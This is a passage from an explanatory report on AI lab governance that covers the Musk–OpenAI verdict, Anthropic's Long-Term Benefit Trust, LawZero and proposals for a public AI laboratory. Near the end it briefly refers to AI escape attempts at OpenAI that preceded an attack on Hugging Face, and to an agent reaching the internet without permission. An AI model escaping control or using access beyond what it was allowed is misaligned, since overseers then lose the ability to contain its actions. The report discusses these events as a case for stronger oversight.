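On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine in Oakland, California, found that Musk had brought both claims too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if they reached that conclusion. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its findings two days later.

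The verdict for OpenAI concerned Musk's delay in suing, so it does not settle whether an attorney general could bring a similar case. No court has approved the way OpenAI became a commercial company.

Musk said he would appeal. He could not normally do so until the whole case was over, so on 19 May he asked the judge to enter a final judgment on the charity claims immediately. By 10 August she had not done so, and he had not filed an appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. It described the Oakland case as closed, but the commentary on Mondaq shows that competition claims were still pending there in August and that the judge had appointed a mediator.

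Two of Musk's companies have a separate competition case against OpenAI in Texas, with a trial set for 15 March 2027. The case concerns ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones and will not decide what OpenAI owes to its founding purpose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021 and chose a different structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it, and it has always sold shares. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

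The Trust holds a single special share that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Another special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. People who buy ordinary shares can profit from the company but cannot outvote the Trust or the founders.

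| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit appoints all of them | The Trust appoints four of seven |
| That body's financial stake | Close to $200 billion | None |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nearly complete in September 2026 | Trustees are separate from the directors they elect |
| Who can enforce the purpose | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Mainly shareholders |

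The bottom row shows Anthropic's main weakness. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how they do so. The public has no equivalent of the official who represents OpenAI's beneficiaries.

The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss him. But the Trust may lose its board majority in practice when one of its seats is empty. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found in early October that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the company's rules let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

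Trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. loops found nothing in the company's certificate that would let shareholders overrule the Trust, but presumes the agreement lets a large majority dissolve the Trust. If so, the strength of the arrangement depends on how large that majority must be, which the public cannot see.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November share offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On the day trading began, Amodei promised the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" over safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic had already warned investors in its filing that safety could slow it down, which makes it harder for them to complain later if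 it does.

The Trust's control over Anthropic's board does not reduce the company's financial obligations, which put it under considerable business pressure. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could easily afford a pause of several months, but it could hardly pay for all these commitments unless its sales grew a great deal.

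### Nonprofits without investors

LawZero is an example of a nonprofit AI developer without investors. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded it in Montreal in June 2025 to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, partly so that this AI can act as a check on other systems. LawZero started with about $30 million from philanthropic donors, while Anthropic's share offering raised about 2,700 times as much.

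LawZero has no shareholders, and its staff hold no shares that would lose value if it delayed a product, so it can choose research that would never make money. But its $30 million would pay for only a small part of a frontier training run, so LawZero's example doesn't show that a nonprofit could build a frontier model with the same freedom.

Donors can also change a nonprofit's direction without owning any of it. Ai2 has no investors, but its work moved toward science and smaller models when its main backer changed what it would fund. But a donor's preferences don't necessarily conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

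### Did the money serve the mission or replace it?

OpenAI has a strong argument that investors made its mission achievable. It has said that donors gave it about $130 million in its early years, which is about a quarter of what Abecassis and colleagues estimate the leading training run of 2025 cost. Without investors, OpenAI would probably have become a respected small laboratory while others built the most capable systems. The OpenAI Foundation now plans to give away more in a year than OpenAI ever received in donations.

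In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), Coons also praised the restructuring, arguing that a nonprofit would remain in control while the company gained the flexibility to compete.

The critics reply that OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. They argue that a small laboratory could have succeeded by doing safety research, publishing its work or helping a more careful developer, as the Charter promised, but that the need to stay at the frontier came to justify everything else. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, partly supported the critics when he testified in the Musk trial. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which leaves out the nonprofit's safety committee.

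Whether OpenAI's restructuring was justified depends partly on whether an organisation has to build frontier AI to influence how it develops. If so, OpenAI needed billions of dollars, and the nonprofit's remaining powers are a reasonable compromise. If not, OpenAI gave up much of its original structure to do something its mission never required.

Investors' money helped OpenAI reach the frontier, which achieved one version of its mission. But the company has kept its best models closed, so this progress came at the expense of openness, the promise that would matter most to a public AI project.

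### What a public project could borrow

A public laboratory could write openness into its legal purpose and name the exceptions. OpenAI's founders left themselves free to decide when open source was "applicable" and later removed that wording, so the attorneys general had no commitment to openness to enforce. A firmer clause might require the laboratory to publish weights, data and code unless an outside panel finds a danger the clause specifies. Changing the clause should require the consent of a court or parliament.

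Like OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratory could separate control from ownership. The OpenAI Foundation's share of the company has apparently shrunk, yet it still appoints the directors. Anthropic's Trust has no financial stake, so a delay would not cost its trustees money. If the Public AI Company that Tan, Jackson and colleagues propose ever needed private investors, it could create a share that gives its holder control regardless of how much of the company the holder owns. It should improve on OpenAI's version by forbidding the holder to give up the share voluntarily.

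The people who supervise the laboratory should not also run it, and they need their own staff. OpenAI provides evidence on both points. The chair of the committee that delayed its releases sits only on the nonprofit's board, but elsewhere the overlap between the two boards makes independent oversight hard to see. One independent chair is weak evidence that separation caused the delays, but separation has little downside. A few full-time specialists would also be a small expense for a laboratory with a budget in the hundreds of millions.

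Their authority should cover training and testing as well as release. If staff at OpenAI had been required to report the escape attempts to the safety committee within a day, the committee would have had a chance to act before the attack on Hugging Face. The laboratory could list in advance the events that staff must report, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to tell the committee.

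More than one outside body should be able to enforce a laboratory's purpose. The attorneys general stopped OpenAI's first plan while it still needed their agreement. Musk's charity claims failed because he brought them too late. A yearly public report, with a right for specified groups to go to court, would help outsiders notice a problem in time to act on it. A government laboratory would especially need this, because the official responsible for enforcing its purpose might work for the minister who wants to change it.

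The laboratory should also pay its staff in cash rather than shares. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023, when they had a lot of money at stake. Cash salaries would not remove loyalty to a popular leader, and the laboratory would lose some people to richer companies, as Ai2 did. But those who stayed would not lose money when the board delayed a release.

Finally, a laboratory can keep enough money in reserve to stop. A laboratory that spends $600 million a year could go six months without new income if it held $300 million. It should also avoid long computing contracts that it can pay for only by selling more every year. This would limit its size, and a government that wanted a frontier model would have to provide much of the money in advance.
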